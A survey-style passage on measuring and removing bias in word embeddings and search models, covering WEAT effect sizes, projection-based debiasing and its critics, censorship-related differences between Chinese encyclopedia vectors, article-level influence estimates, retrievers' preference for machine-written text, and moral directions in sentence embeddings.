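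For two target sets of equal size, the effect size $d$ can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 whenever all the words within each set have the same score and the two sets' scores differ. If every male name scored 0.011 and every female name 0.010, the difference would be 0.001, the standard deviation 0.0005 and the effect size 2. The 1.81 for careers therefore shows that the scores of male and female names separate cleanly, but the gap between them could still be small.

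*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) questions the parallel with psychology. The human test is meant to detect associations that people may not report or even know about. Text contains these associations but also openly stated opinions, and cosine similarity does not separate the two. A match with the human results is therefore weak evidence that the vectors contain unconscious attitudes in particular.

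### Deleting the direction

If one direction holds the gender information, it should be possible to delete it. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", by subtracting the part of the vector that lies along $g$:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

The new vector $w'$ is at right angles to $g$, since $w' \cdot g = w \cdot g - w \cdot g = 0$. The method then scales it back to length 1. Words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" keep their gender, but a second step makes the two differ only along $g$, so that "babysit" is equally close to both. English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one, and the second step erases that difference. A gentler version of the method keeps more of the original space but removes less of the bias.

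The deletion changed some words' neighbours. The occupations closest to "softball" rather than "football" included receptionist, waitress and registered nurse before the deletion, and infielder and major leaguer afterwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67 percent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They report that the deletion greatly reduced bias and that the vectors remained useful for clustering and analogies.

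Gonen and Goldberg (2019) disputed this in *Lipstick on a Pig*. They showed that the words which had leaned male or female before the deletion could still be sorted into their old groups afterwards. An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate be gender, the second caring work and the third building work:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (2, 4, 1) | (0, 4, 1) |
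| hairdresser | (2, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| plumber | (−2, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

Making all three words exactly neutral on the gender scale leaves the cosine between nurse and hairdresser at 0.97 and raises the cosine between nurse and plumber from −0.06 to 0.24. Nurse is still far closer to hairdresser, and a program can easily separate the women's jobs from the man's using the other two coordinates.

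With real vectors the deletion may change even less. For two words of length 1, the gender direction contributes

$$(w \cdot g)(v \cdot g)$$

to their cosine. Across 327 occupations in the Google vectors, the average size of $w \cdot g$ was 0.08. Two typical occupations that lean the same way would therefore owe only about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.006 of their cosine to $g$. For words with a strong lean of 0.3 each, it would be 0.09. That can be most of a small similarity, as with "receptionist" and "softball", but it is a minor part of the similarity between two related jobs.

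Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, illustrate Gonen and Goldberg's point with "math" and "delicate". Both words might be equally close to "he" and "she", while "math" is still close to "scientific" and "delicate" to "caring". The stereotype then remains in the pattern of neighbours. This matters if a company trains a program on such vectors to sort job applications, because the program can learn from any coordinate that helps it repeat past decisions, including those that still separate words by gender stereotype.

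A natural response is to delete more directions. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a classifier to detect gender, delete the direction it uses, and repeat with a new classifier. This is more thorough, but it targets information that a straight dividing line can separate, so a more flexible classifier may still detect gender. Each deletion can also remove something useful. If most texts about midwives are about women, no purely mathematical rule can determine how much of the vector for "midwife" reflects gender and how much reflects the job.

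Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak examined the deletion in vectors trained on Reddit posts. For gender, words that fit a stereotype and words that contradict it mostly moved together, and only "hers" changed position much relative to the two groups. For religion, the average differences shrank, but the relative position of "muslim" didn't improve. An average can therefore make a method look effective when the individual words have hardly changed.

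### How reliable the measures are

The average lean of 0.08 was one reason Bolukbasi and colleagues considered the Google vectors biased. It's hard to know whether that number is large without something to compare it with. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the average size of the cosine with any fixed direction is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

which is 0.046 for 300 dimensions and 0.11 for 50. The occupations lean less than twice as far as random vectors would, and random vectors in a 50-dimensional space would lean further than they do. The score alone is therefore poor evidence. The order of the occupations is much better evidence, because random vectors wouldn't put homemaker at one end and captain near the other.

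In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) found that the average gender lean fell towards zero when they trained word2vec on the same Wikipedia articles with more dimensions. The number of dimensions affected the score more than the choice of text did, and in one case it changed whether Twitter or Wikipedia looked more biased. A developer could therefore seem to reduce bias by using longer vectors. The ranking of professions was fairly stable from about 128 dimensions upwards, so comparisons within one space are safer than comparisons between spaces of different sizes.

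The choice of words also affects the results. No list of neutral occupations or gendered pairs is complete, so each is in effect a sample. Mirzaev and colleagues resampled the lists many times and compared vectors trained on different Reddit forums. The politics forum had scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation between lists. The programming forum scored higher than the politics forum by more than that variation could explain.

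In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, Rozado (2019) found no difference between male and female terms when he used the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from the WEAT. But when he used a standard dictionary of 3,623 positive and negative words, most of the seven sets of vectors he tested associated positive words with women. Sixteen further word lists, apart from the WEAT's own, mostly gave the same result. Randomly dropping a quarter of the words that defined each group hardly changed his results, so the WEAT's short list of pleasant and unpleasant words seems to have been the problem.

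Researchers have also questioned the statistics. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object that the test averages away most of the variation before it measures anything. A name might be close to two career words and far from six others, but the test would keep only the mean. They add that most studies include no control words, so a reader can't tell whether "nurse" is closer to "she" than an unrelated word would be.

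Their alternative uses the individual cosine distances to estimate the average distance from each word, and from the list as a whole, to four groups: attributes that fit the stereotype, attributes from a different stereotype, neutral words and ordinary words about people. Each estimate comes with a range of plausible values, and these ranges were wide for the usual short lists. On their gender list, jobs that fit the stereotype and jobs that contradict it were about the same distance from the gendered words in both the Google and the GloVe vectors. However, gender was the only subject for which some individual words showed noticeable differences.

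Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak go too far when they suggest that chance easily produces results like those of Caliskan and colleagues. With eight names in each group and no real difference, the effect size would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{8}} = 0.5$$

The 1.81 for names and careers is more than three and a half standard deviations from zero, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck in dividing up the names. The 1.06 for maths and arts is only about two standard deviations from zero. But the WEAT regroups only the names, not the career and family words, so its p-value can't show whether other career words would have given the same result. Wide ranges show that a dozen jobs are too few to settle whether a space is biased.

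Even a perfect measure of bias in a vector space might not predict harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) found that the amount of bias in a space doesn't predict the amount in an application built on it. An application adds its own training data, which may contain stronger stereotypes than the vectors do. It may also adjust the vectors or make little use of the gender direction. An application therefore still needs testing when its vectors have a low WEAT score, and a high score doesn't prove that Mary's page will rank below John's.

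### Vectors as a record of a culture

Some researchers regard these associations as information about the society that produced the text. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender lean of 50 occupation words in GloVe with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States in 2015, and found a correlation of 0.90. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with census figures was 0.84. Rozado found similar patterns for other subjects, such as the wealth of countries and the price of car brands.

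Bryson (2016) concluded more broadly on her blog that if the meaning of a word is no more or less than how people use it, then prejudice is part of that meaning, and a machine that learns language from large collections of text will absorb it. She and her co-authors also suggest language learning as a default explanation for prejudice in people. They propose that researchers check whether someone could have picked up a prejudice just by learning the language before looking for a more complicated cause.

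Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues tested the idea across countries in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. They collected English-language tweets from 2018, trained separate word2vec vectors for 99 countries, and measured how much more strongly groups of words were associated with women than with men in each country. They compared these associations with 18 measures of the gap between women and men, such as literacy and seats in parliament.

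Words about government leaned more female in countries where women had more political power. This lean accounted for 28 percent of the variation in the political empowerment index, 25 percent in the share of women among ministers and 16 percent in the share of women in parliament. It accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in educational attainment, so it didn't simply reflect a country's overall gender equality. None of four groups of random words accounted for more than 9 percent of the variation in any measure.

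A simple explanation is that people in a country with many female ministers write "she" near "minister" more often. The vectors would then reflect who governs, but not necessarily what anyone thinks about women in government. Another result is harder to interpret. Across the American states and Washington, D.C., words such as "dangerous" and "scary" were more closely associated with women where women earned less relative to men, and this association accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the pay gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men in some cultures assert dominance when their masculinity is threatened. Tweets seem to be weak evidence for that explanation, given how many combinations of words and statistics the researchers tried.

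The study has other weaknesses. In most of the 99 countries, people who tweet in English aren't typical of the population. Some countries supplied very little text (Mauritius had 98,000 tweets), so their vectors are likely to be unstable. Friedman and colleagues also used a fifth of the countries to choose the best words from each group, then included those countries in the final calculation, which probably raised the figures somewhat. Even so, the results for government words make the associations hard to dismiss as noise.

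The correlation of 0.90 means that occupations with more women lean more female in the vectors. It would be just as high if the vectors doubled every difference, so it doesn't show that the differences are the right size. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak point out that people write about heads far more often than kidneys, although they have both. They cite evidence that text also exaggerates the real imbalance between men and women in different jobs.

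An accurate statistic about a group can still lead to a mistake about a person. Suppose one in five computer science students is a woman. Mary's page already shows that she studies computer science, so her name is irrelevant to whether the page matches the search. A search engine that ranks her lower because of her name is using a statistic about other people instead of what her page shows. Search engines would do better with the stereotype removed from the vectors, but a historian studying how newspapers wrote about women needs it left in.

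Rozado thinks the word "bias" is too broad. Of 28 papers he found on bias in word vectors, 26 dealt with gender, and none considered that an association might disadvantage men. His own tests found negative associations with old age, the working class, Muslims, political conservatives and names popular among African Americans. But the positive terms near words for women don't show who is disadvantaged. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already noted that a compliment can do harm. If being close to "attractive" moves women's names away from "professional", for example, women may be disadvantaged.

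### When the sentence states the gender

A static vector for "plumber" stays the same even when a sentence says the plumber is a woman, but a language model's hidden state for the word could change to correct the stereotype. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) tested whether it does.

They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. To find a gender direction, they trained a linear classifier to separate the hidden states of words such as "father" and "mother". It did so with just over 92 percent accuracy. They then gave the model 5,148 short sentences such as "She is a plumber" and used the classifier's direction to read a gender from the hidden state of the job title.

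The classifier's reading matched the gender of the sentence's subject in 82.5 percent of cases when the job fitted the stereotype and 43.7 percent when it didn't. The detailed results are more informative because many Dutch job titles have both an unmarked form that can refer to anyone and a feminine form with its own ending, like *verpleger* and *verpleegster* for a nurse. The table shows the share of job titles that the classifier read as female, calculated from the figures in Klein and colleagues.

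| Job title | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male job, unmarked title | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female job, unmarked title | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male job, feminine title | – | 83% |
| Mostly female job, feminine title | – | 97% |

With unmarked titles, changing the subject from a man to a woman had almost no effect on the share of titles read as female. The job and the feminine ending each had a large effect.

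This doesn't quite show that the model ignores the subject. The classifier only detects which side of a dividing line the hidden state falls on, and the word "woman" could move that state a long way towards the line without pushing it across. The information may also be stored in the hidden states of other words. A text-embedding model that averages the hidden states of all the words would include the one for "woman", even if the one for "plumber" hadn't changed.

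The model was also small, and one trained on much more text might make better use of the subject. Some of the result probably reflects Dutch grammar as much as stereotypes. Writers often use the feminine form for a woman, so the unmarked form would mostly have referred to men in the books. Klein and colleagues also counted a job as female if more than half the people in it were women, so a job with 51 percent women was in the same group as one with 95 percent.

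Their experiment is also relevant to attempts to remove gender. The best single coordinate predicted gender with over 77 percent accuracy, but the classifier was still over 92 percent accurate when retrained on the other 767 coordinates. Gender was spread across many coordinates, much as Ravfogel and colleagues had found for static vectors.

Hidden states are also harder to use as a record of a culture. Plisiecki (2026) argues in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that static vectors still appeal to social scientists for this reason. A researcher who uses a language model has to choose a layer, often without good justification, and the hidden states there mix meaning with grammar, punctuation and word frequency. A static vector blends the different senses of a word, but a researcher can list its neighbours and see what a direction stands for.

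Klein and colleagues didn't test an application, so their figures can't show how often a search engine or translation program would make a mistake. A developer can measure that more directly by running the Carnegie Mellon example as an actual test. The test needs only a set of otherwise identical pages, half with men's names and half with women's, and a count of how often each group ranks higher.

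## Experiments that trace a slant to the training data

Word vectors associate occupations more strongly with female words when more women work in them, but this correlation alone doesn't prove that the training text causes the association. A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the vectors change too. Researchers have run this test, or one close to it, for political censorship, gender stereotypes and the tendency of some search models to rank text written by language models above equivalent human text.

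### Two Chinese encyclopedias

The Chinese government has blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia on and off since 2001, and completely since May 2015. Readers in mainland China mostly use Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that had 16 million entries in 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese-language Wikipedia. Its editors must register under their real names, and every edit goes through review before publication. For political subjects, its rules accept only government media as sources. Yang and Roberts (2021) report in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* that the site returned an error when they tried to create an entry on the June Fourth Movement, the protests of 1989.

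Yang and Roberts used ten groups of political words to compare word2vec vectors that other researchers had trained on the two encyclopedias with the same algorithm. For the democracy group, they collected the 50 nearest neighbours of the Chinese word for "democracy" in each space. Three native speakers then kept the synonyms and narrower terms, such as "multi-party system" and "democratic rights". For historical events and people the Communist Party denounces, Yang and Roberts used names.

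Their test adapts the association test of Caliskan and colleagues, with positive and negative words as the two attribute sets. The effect size compares the scores $s$ of the same words in the two spaces:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\, s_{\text{Baidu}} - \operatorname{mean}\, s_{\text{Wikipedia}}}{\operatorname{std}\, s}$$

A negative result means Baidu Baike's vectors are less favourable. Yang and Roberts ran the test once with words from Party propaganda ("stability" and "prosperity" against "turmoil" and "decline") and once with a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

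| Group of words | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Protest | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |

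The differences go in both directions, so a generally gloomier tone in one encyclopedia can't explain them. But for freedom and protest, the encyclopedias differ clearly only on the propaganda words. Baidu Baike's vectors associate freedom and protest more with instability, but not more with bad things in general.

The result for people the Party denounces differs from the others. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike has too little text about them. Although Wikipedia is much smaller, it has more pages linking to two thirds of these people than Baidu Baike does. The group is also mixed, since it includes the dissident Liu Xiaobo and the Dalai Lama as well as Jiang Qing and the rest of the Gang of Four, whom few encyclopedias would describe favorably.

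### From the vectors to the headlines

To see whether the difference matters in an application, Yang and Roberts trained classifiers to label Chinese news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time and changing only the word vectors. They then tested the classifiers on thousands of Google News headlines that contained the political words.

Overall accuracy was similar with both sets of vectors. The best classifier, a small neural network, reached 82.8 percent with Baidu Baike's and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia's. But the mistakes differed. Compared with Wikipedia's vectors, Baidu Baike's lowered the average label of headlines about democracy by 0.08 with the simplest classifier and by 0.04 with the neural network, though the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). These are net shifts of eight and four headlines in a hundred from positive to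 negative if the labels are 0 and 1, or half that if they are −1 and 1. Baidu Baike's vectors also raised the average label of headlines about people the Party praises by 0.06 with all three classifiers.

In one headline, the Taiwanese president hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. Human readers labelled it positive, as did the simplest classifier with Wikipedia's vectors, but the same classifier labelled it negative with Baidu Baike's vectors. Wikipedia's vectors aren't a neutral standard, though. With them, the classifier gave a positive label to a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture, while human readers and the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative.

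The two spaces differed most on words about the Communist Party, but this produced almost no difference in the headlines. The size of a slant in the vectors is therefore a poor predictor of its size in an application, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found for gender.

Only the vectors changed in the headline test, so it is good evidence that they caused the different labels. It is harder to establish that censorship caused the vectors to differ, because the encyclopedias also differ in size, choice of subjects and who writes them. Some of these differences result from censorship too. Yang and Roberts cite a finding that when China blocked Wikipedia in 2005, even editors outside the blocked area contributed less, because they had fewer readers. Yang and Roberts accept that they can't isolate the effect of censorship from everything else.

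Vectors trained on the Party newspaper *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia's in much the same way as Baidu Baike's did. Censorship could explain this, but so could Baidu Baike's editors sharing the newspaper's views. The comparison also lacks non-political words as a control. If words about cooking or football differed by 0.5 as well, the result for democracy would be much less interesting.

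### Estimating the effect of one newspaper article

A cleaner experiment changes a single collection of text and leaves everything else alone. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this with 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They wanted to know how much each article contributed to GloVe's association of science with men and the arts with women. If $B$ is the score on the association test, the contribution of an article is

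$$\Delta B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

where $w$ stands for the original vectors and $\tilde{w}$ for the vectors GloVe would have learned without the article. Nobody can retrain GloVe 1.4 million times, so Brunet and colleagues estimate $\tilde{w}$.

They start from the table of co-occurrence counts on which GloVe trains. This table is the sum of the tables for the individual articles, so removing article $k$ just means subtracting its counts:

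$$\tilde{X} = X - X^{(k)}$$

Next, they hold the context vectors $u_j$ and the frequency terms $b_i$ and $c_j$ at their trained values and let only the word vectors move. This isn't quite what would happen in retraining, but it splits one enormous problem into a small one for each word. The slope of the loss for word $i$ is then

$$g_i(X) = 2\sum_j f(X_{ij})\,(w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij})\,u_j$$

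where $f$ gives more weight to common pairs of words. After training, this slope is close to zero, because the vector already fits the counts as well as it can. Putting in the reduced counts makes the slope non-zero, and the new slope indicates which way the vector would move. To estimate how far, they divide by the curvature $H_i$ of the loss:

$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - H_i^{-1}\,[\,g_i(\tilde{X}) - g_i(X)\,], \qquad H_i = 2\sum_j f(X_{ij})\,u_j u_j^{\top}$$

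Finally, they recalculate the association score with the new vectors. The test uses only 32 words, so they only have to update the vectors of those that occur in the article.

A one-dimensional example shows roughly how accurate the formula is. Suppose a word has a single context with $u = 1$ and no frequency terms, so that its best vector is the logarithm of the count. With a count of 20, this is 3.00. Removing an article that contains one of the 20 occurrences should lower it by 0.051, and the formula gives 0.049 (with GloVe's usual weighting). Removing ten occurrences should lower it by 0.69, but the formula gives only 0.41 because it still uses the curvature from before the removal. The formula is accurate for small changes but underestimates large ones, and Brunet and colleagues saw the same tendency in real vectors when they removed enough articles to reverse the association.

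### Checking the estimates by retraining

Brunet and colleagues tested their estimates by removing groups of 100 to 10,000 articles that they had identified as influential with their formula, then retraining GloVe five times for each group. Removing one article wouldn't have been a useful test, because a typical article contributes almost nothing to the score, and GloVe's scores vary between runs on the same text. The original score was 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12. They repeated the experiment with a small Wikipedia written in simple English, and with a harmless association between musical instruments and pleasant words.

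The predicted and actual scores agreed closely in all four combinations, with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985. Of the 40 groups chosen by the formula, 38 changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 groups chosen at random, so removing just any articles would not have had the same effect. The $r^2$ is less impressive than it looks, because the groups were designed to push the score strongly up or down, which makes a high correlation easier to get. It also doesn't show that the estimate for any one article is accurate.

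Removing just 1,000 articles, or 0.07 percent of the collection, was enough to reverse the association between science and men. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to GloVe's score also lowered the score of word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11, so their influence isn't limited to one algorithm. Accuracy on analogies didn't noticeably change.

Most of the top articles have the effect one would expect. Those that strengthened the association include obituaries of male astronomers and a list of 60 new members of an academy of sciences, nearly all men. An article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy weakened it. A few are puzzling, such as an events guide that strengthened the association even though it mentions a women's science group. Some of the most influential articles contain none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms, so a search for those words would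 have missed them.

But a suspicious number of these articles are about astronomy. "Astronomy" is the rarest science word in the test and "hers" is the rarest female word, and the vectors of rare words change most when text is removed. Because the test gives every word in a list equal weight, a handful of articles about astronomers can shift the whole score. The figure of 0.07 percent therefore partly reflects the test's design. A developer could improve the score by deleting some articles about astronomy while leaving stereotypes about physics and chemistry largely in place.

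An influential article isn't necessarily prejudiced. An entirely accurate obituary of a male astronomer can still strengthen the gender association, and deleting it would remove true information about astronomy along with the slant.

### Search models that prefer machine-written text

In 2024 Dai and colleagues found a different kind of slant in embedding models used for search. They had a language model rewrite human documents without changing the meaning, then searched a collection containing both versions. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) credits them with discovering that mainstream neural search models tend to rank the rewritten versions higher. The literature calls this "source bias", but "machine-text preference" is a clearer name.

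The first measurements compared how well the models ranked relevant human documents and relevant machine-written ones. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object that this confuses preference with relevance. In their invented example, human documents take six of the first ten places, including the top two, but nobody has judged whether those two are relevant. The relevance-based score is then 0.93 for machine text and 0.68 for human text, even though the ranking favours human text.

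Their alternative depends only on whether a human or a machine wrote each of the top results, not on relevance. It gives the result at rank $i$ a weight of $1/\log_2(1+i)$, then subtracts the machine-written share of the total weight from the human-written share. A score of −0.10 means that machine text has 55 percent of the total weight and human text has 45 percent. If the collection contains a human-written and a machine-written version of every document, a search model with no preference should score around zero.

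Researchers have proposed several causes. One is shared architecture, since neural search models and the language models that write the text are built in similar ways. Another is distribution mismatch, a difference in the overall statistics of machine and human text. That is hard to test until someone specifies which statistics matter. *Perplexity Trap* does specify one. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

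$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words. In one large collection of web passages, the human-written versions average 15.0 and the machine-written versions 11.1. According to *Perplexity Trap*, search models overrate passages with low perplexity.

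### Learning the preference from relevance labels

All of these explanations leave out the examples used to train the search model. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 14 datasets. Five had been trained mainly on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All five favoured machine-generated text on every dataset, though not always significantly. General-purpose text-embedding models and models trained without such labels gave mixed results, and some clearly favoured human text.

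To test for a cause, they took three of the models trained without labels and trained them further on MS MARCO, a widely used collection of labelled web searches. Positive scores in the table mean a preference for human text. The averages are calculated from their results.

| Model | MS MARCO, before | MS MARCO, after | Average of 14 datasets, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +0.280 | +0.012 | +0.02 | −0.07 |
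| E5 | +0.094 | −0.044 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| SimCSE | +0.384 | −0.053 | +0.17 | −0.09 |

The shift towards machine text occurred in 34 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, so Huang and colleagues slightly overstate it when they call it consistent. In the other eight, the model favoured machine text before training and did so less afterwards. Labelled training seems to move models towards a moderate preference for machine text, whatever their initial preference.

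The training also made the models much better at search, but a comparison between models is evidence against the explanation that good search models simply recognise clearer writing. On a dataset of questions about Wikipedia, DRAGON (trained on relevance labels) and the general-purpose version of E5 were equally good at finding relevant passages, but DRAGON scored −0.099 and E5 scored +0.153.

Huang and colleagues' explanation is that relevant passages in the training data differ from the rest in style as well as content. They tend to come from edited sources, so they have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary, as machine text does. Contrastive training rewards a model for using any difference that separates right answers from wrong ones. If $M$ is a passage's meaning and $A$ its style, the ideal score for a query $q$ is, apart from a constant,

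$$s = \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}(M \mid q)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(M \mid q)} + \log\frac{p_{\text{right}}(A \mid q, M)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(A \mid q, M)}$$

Suppose 60 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones are in polished prose, regardless of their meaning. The second term is then log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for a polished passage and −0.41 for an unpolished one, so of two passages with identical content, the polished one scores 0.81 higher. Scoring passages this way is the correct way to minimise the training loss. The model has learned a real pattern in its training data, but that pattern doesn't help with the search.

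If this account is correct, the preference should shrink when the right and wrong answers have the same style. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT on MS MARCO with three choices of wrong answers. When the wrong answers were passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, the average score was −0.023. When they added one similar-looking passage from the general collection for each question, it was −0.097, and with only those passages it was −0.109. This is the best evidence for their explanation, because the experiment changes the supposed cause directly. But wrong answers from other questions are also easier to reject, and the model trained on them was worse at search, so Huang and colleagues call the labels a plausible contributor and not the only cause.

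*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), published two months earlier, also found that training on MS MARCO produces a preference for machine-written text, and that training on machine-written text strengthens it. Among other human-written training datasets, one of questions about Wikipedia moved models towards human text, and one of scientific claims had no consistent effect. So labels don't always teach a model to prefer machine text, and it isn't yet clear which features of a dataset determine whether they do.

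The paper also found that perplexity doesn't explain the preference well, even when it is calculated from the search model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues report correlations between perplexity and search scores of only −0.021 to −0.033, so perplexity accounts for at most about a tenth of a percent of the variation. This may understate its importance, because most of the variation comes from what the passages are about, and a tiny effect could still decide between two versions of the same passage. Perplexity is probably one of several stylistic cues behind the preference.

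### Removing the preference without retraining

For a model that is already in use, Huang and colleagues propose deleting one direction from every passage's embedding, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for gender. They find the direction by averaging the difference between the embeddings of machine and human versions over 1,100 pairs of passages from other datasets. Deleting it reduced the preference for machine text in all five models trained on relevance labels. The average over five datasets went from −0.093 to −0.009 for ANCE, but only from −0.105 to −0.070 for DRAGON. The direction came from text written by Llama 2, but deleting it also reduced the preference for text by a newer model, Qwen3-32B, in 23 of 25 cases. The preference that remains in DRAGON suggests that one direction doesn't capture everything that distinguishes machine text. Deleting the gender direction similarly left stereotypes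 in the pattern of neighbours.

### Keyword search follows the query

Earlier studies had found that keyword search prefers human text. Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that this depends on who writes the query. It tested four keyword formulas on eight datasets, with documents rewritten by Llama 3 and queries rewritten by GPT-4. With human queries, BM25's average score was 0.18 in favour of human text. With rewritten queries, it was 0.03, and on three of the eight datasets the preference reversed slightly. (These scores cover the first 200 results, so they aren't comparable with the ones for neural search.)

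Word choice explains the preference. Language models tend to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so a query typed by a person will more often match the human version of a document, and a query written by a language model will more often match the machine version. Across datasets and types of query, the preference correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the gap in how closely the two sets of documents matched the queries' word frequencies.

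The paper also proves that keyword scores are highest when documents and queries have the same word frequencies, but the proof assumes that queries and documents are independent of each other. That is hardly true of the top results in a search, so the correlations are the better evidence. Another test used answers that ChatGPT had written from scratch, rather than the rewritten documents used in the other tests. With human questions, BM25 still favored the human answers, by 0.15.

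### Answers built on retrieved documents

Suppose a language model answers questions from a plant's database, which contains both the original manual and a machine-written summary. The manual forbids opening valve 4 while the pump is running, but the summary omits the condition about the pump. A search model biased toward machine-written text is more likely to rank the summary first, and the language model may then leave the condition out of its answer.

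The experiments don't measure how often this would happen, because they compare versions with the same meaning. If both versions are accurate, it matters little which one the model reads. A score of −0.10 is also a modest advantage that wouldn't push human text out of the results altogether. The larger worry is that if a company saves the model's answers in the same database, later searches can return them as sources, and an error in one answer can spread to others.

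Adding keyword search may help offset the embeddings' slant because it favors human text, but it works best on the user's own words. Many systems now have a language model rewrite the question before searching, which removes most of that preference. A developer could run the keyword search on the original question and use the rewritten one only for the embeddings.

Recording where each document came from would be more reliable. If a summary and its original both match a question, the system can then give the model the original. Developers can also test their own search model by adding machine-written versions of a few hundred documents and counting how often each version ranks higher. This is worth doing even for a general-purpose model, because the ones Huang and colleagues tested didn't all favor the same version.

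## Moral and political judgements read from a vector space

The text that teaches a model about style also records what people approve of and condemn. In 2019 Jentzsch and colleagues built the Moral Choice Machine, a program that tries to read these attitudes from sentence embeddings. To score an action such as lying, it embeds a question $q$ ("Should I lie?") and two possible answers, then compares their cosine similarities:

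$$\text{score} = \cos(\text{"Yes, you should"},\, q) - \cos(\text{"No, you should not"},\, q)$$

The program averages this over ten questions, including "Is it okay to...?", "Is it allowed to...?" and "Is it polite to...?". A positive average marks the action as something one should do, and a negative average as something one shouldn't.

The results were uneven. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019), in *BERT has a Moral Compass*, ran the program with two text-embedding models. With the older model, "pursue the truth" scored −0.048 and "kill people" −0.047. With the newer model, based on BERT, "waste time" had the lowest score, and "kill people" wasn't among the ten lowest.

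### The moral direction

Schramowski and colleagues then dropped the answers and looked for a single direction, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for gender. Good and bad actions don't come in natural pairs like "he" and "she", so they used 64 verbs, ranging from "smile" and "volunteer" to "torture" and "murder", with a few neutral ones such as "go". They put each verb into the ten questions and averaged the embeddings. Principal component analysis (PCA) then found the direction $m$ along which these averages varied most. The score of a new phrase with embedding $u$ is its projection onto that direction:

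$$\text{score}(u) = u \cdot m$$

Finally, they divided all the scores by the size of the one for "kill people", which therefore scores −1.

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) compared the moral direction's scores with people's answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Should I kill time?". The scores correlated at 0.78 with the answers of 29 participants in Darmstadt and at 0.79 with those of 234 online participants from ten countries. In the table, a human score of 1 means that everyone said yes, and −1 that everyone said no.

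| Action | Moral direction | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The direction clearly responds to context, since it separates killing time from killing people. But it places helping old people well below helping in general. It also places eating meat almost as low as stealing money, although 90 percent of the online group said yes to eating meat.

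In a second test of context, the program had to choose the more acceptable of two similar statements, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person. It was right for 84 percent of 966 pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

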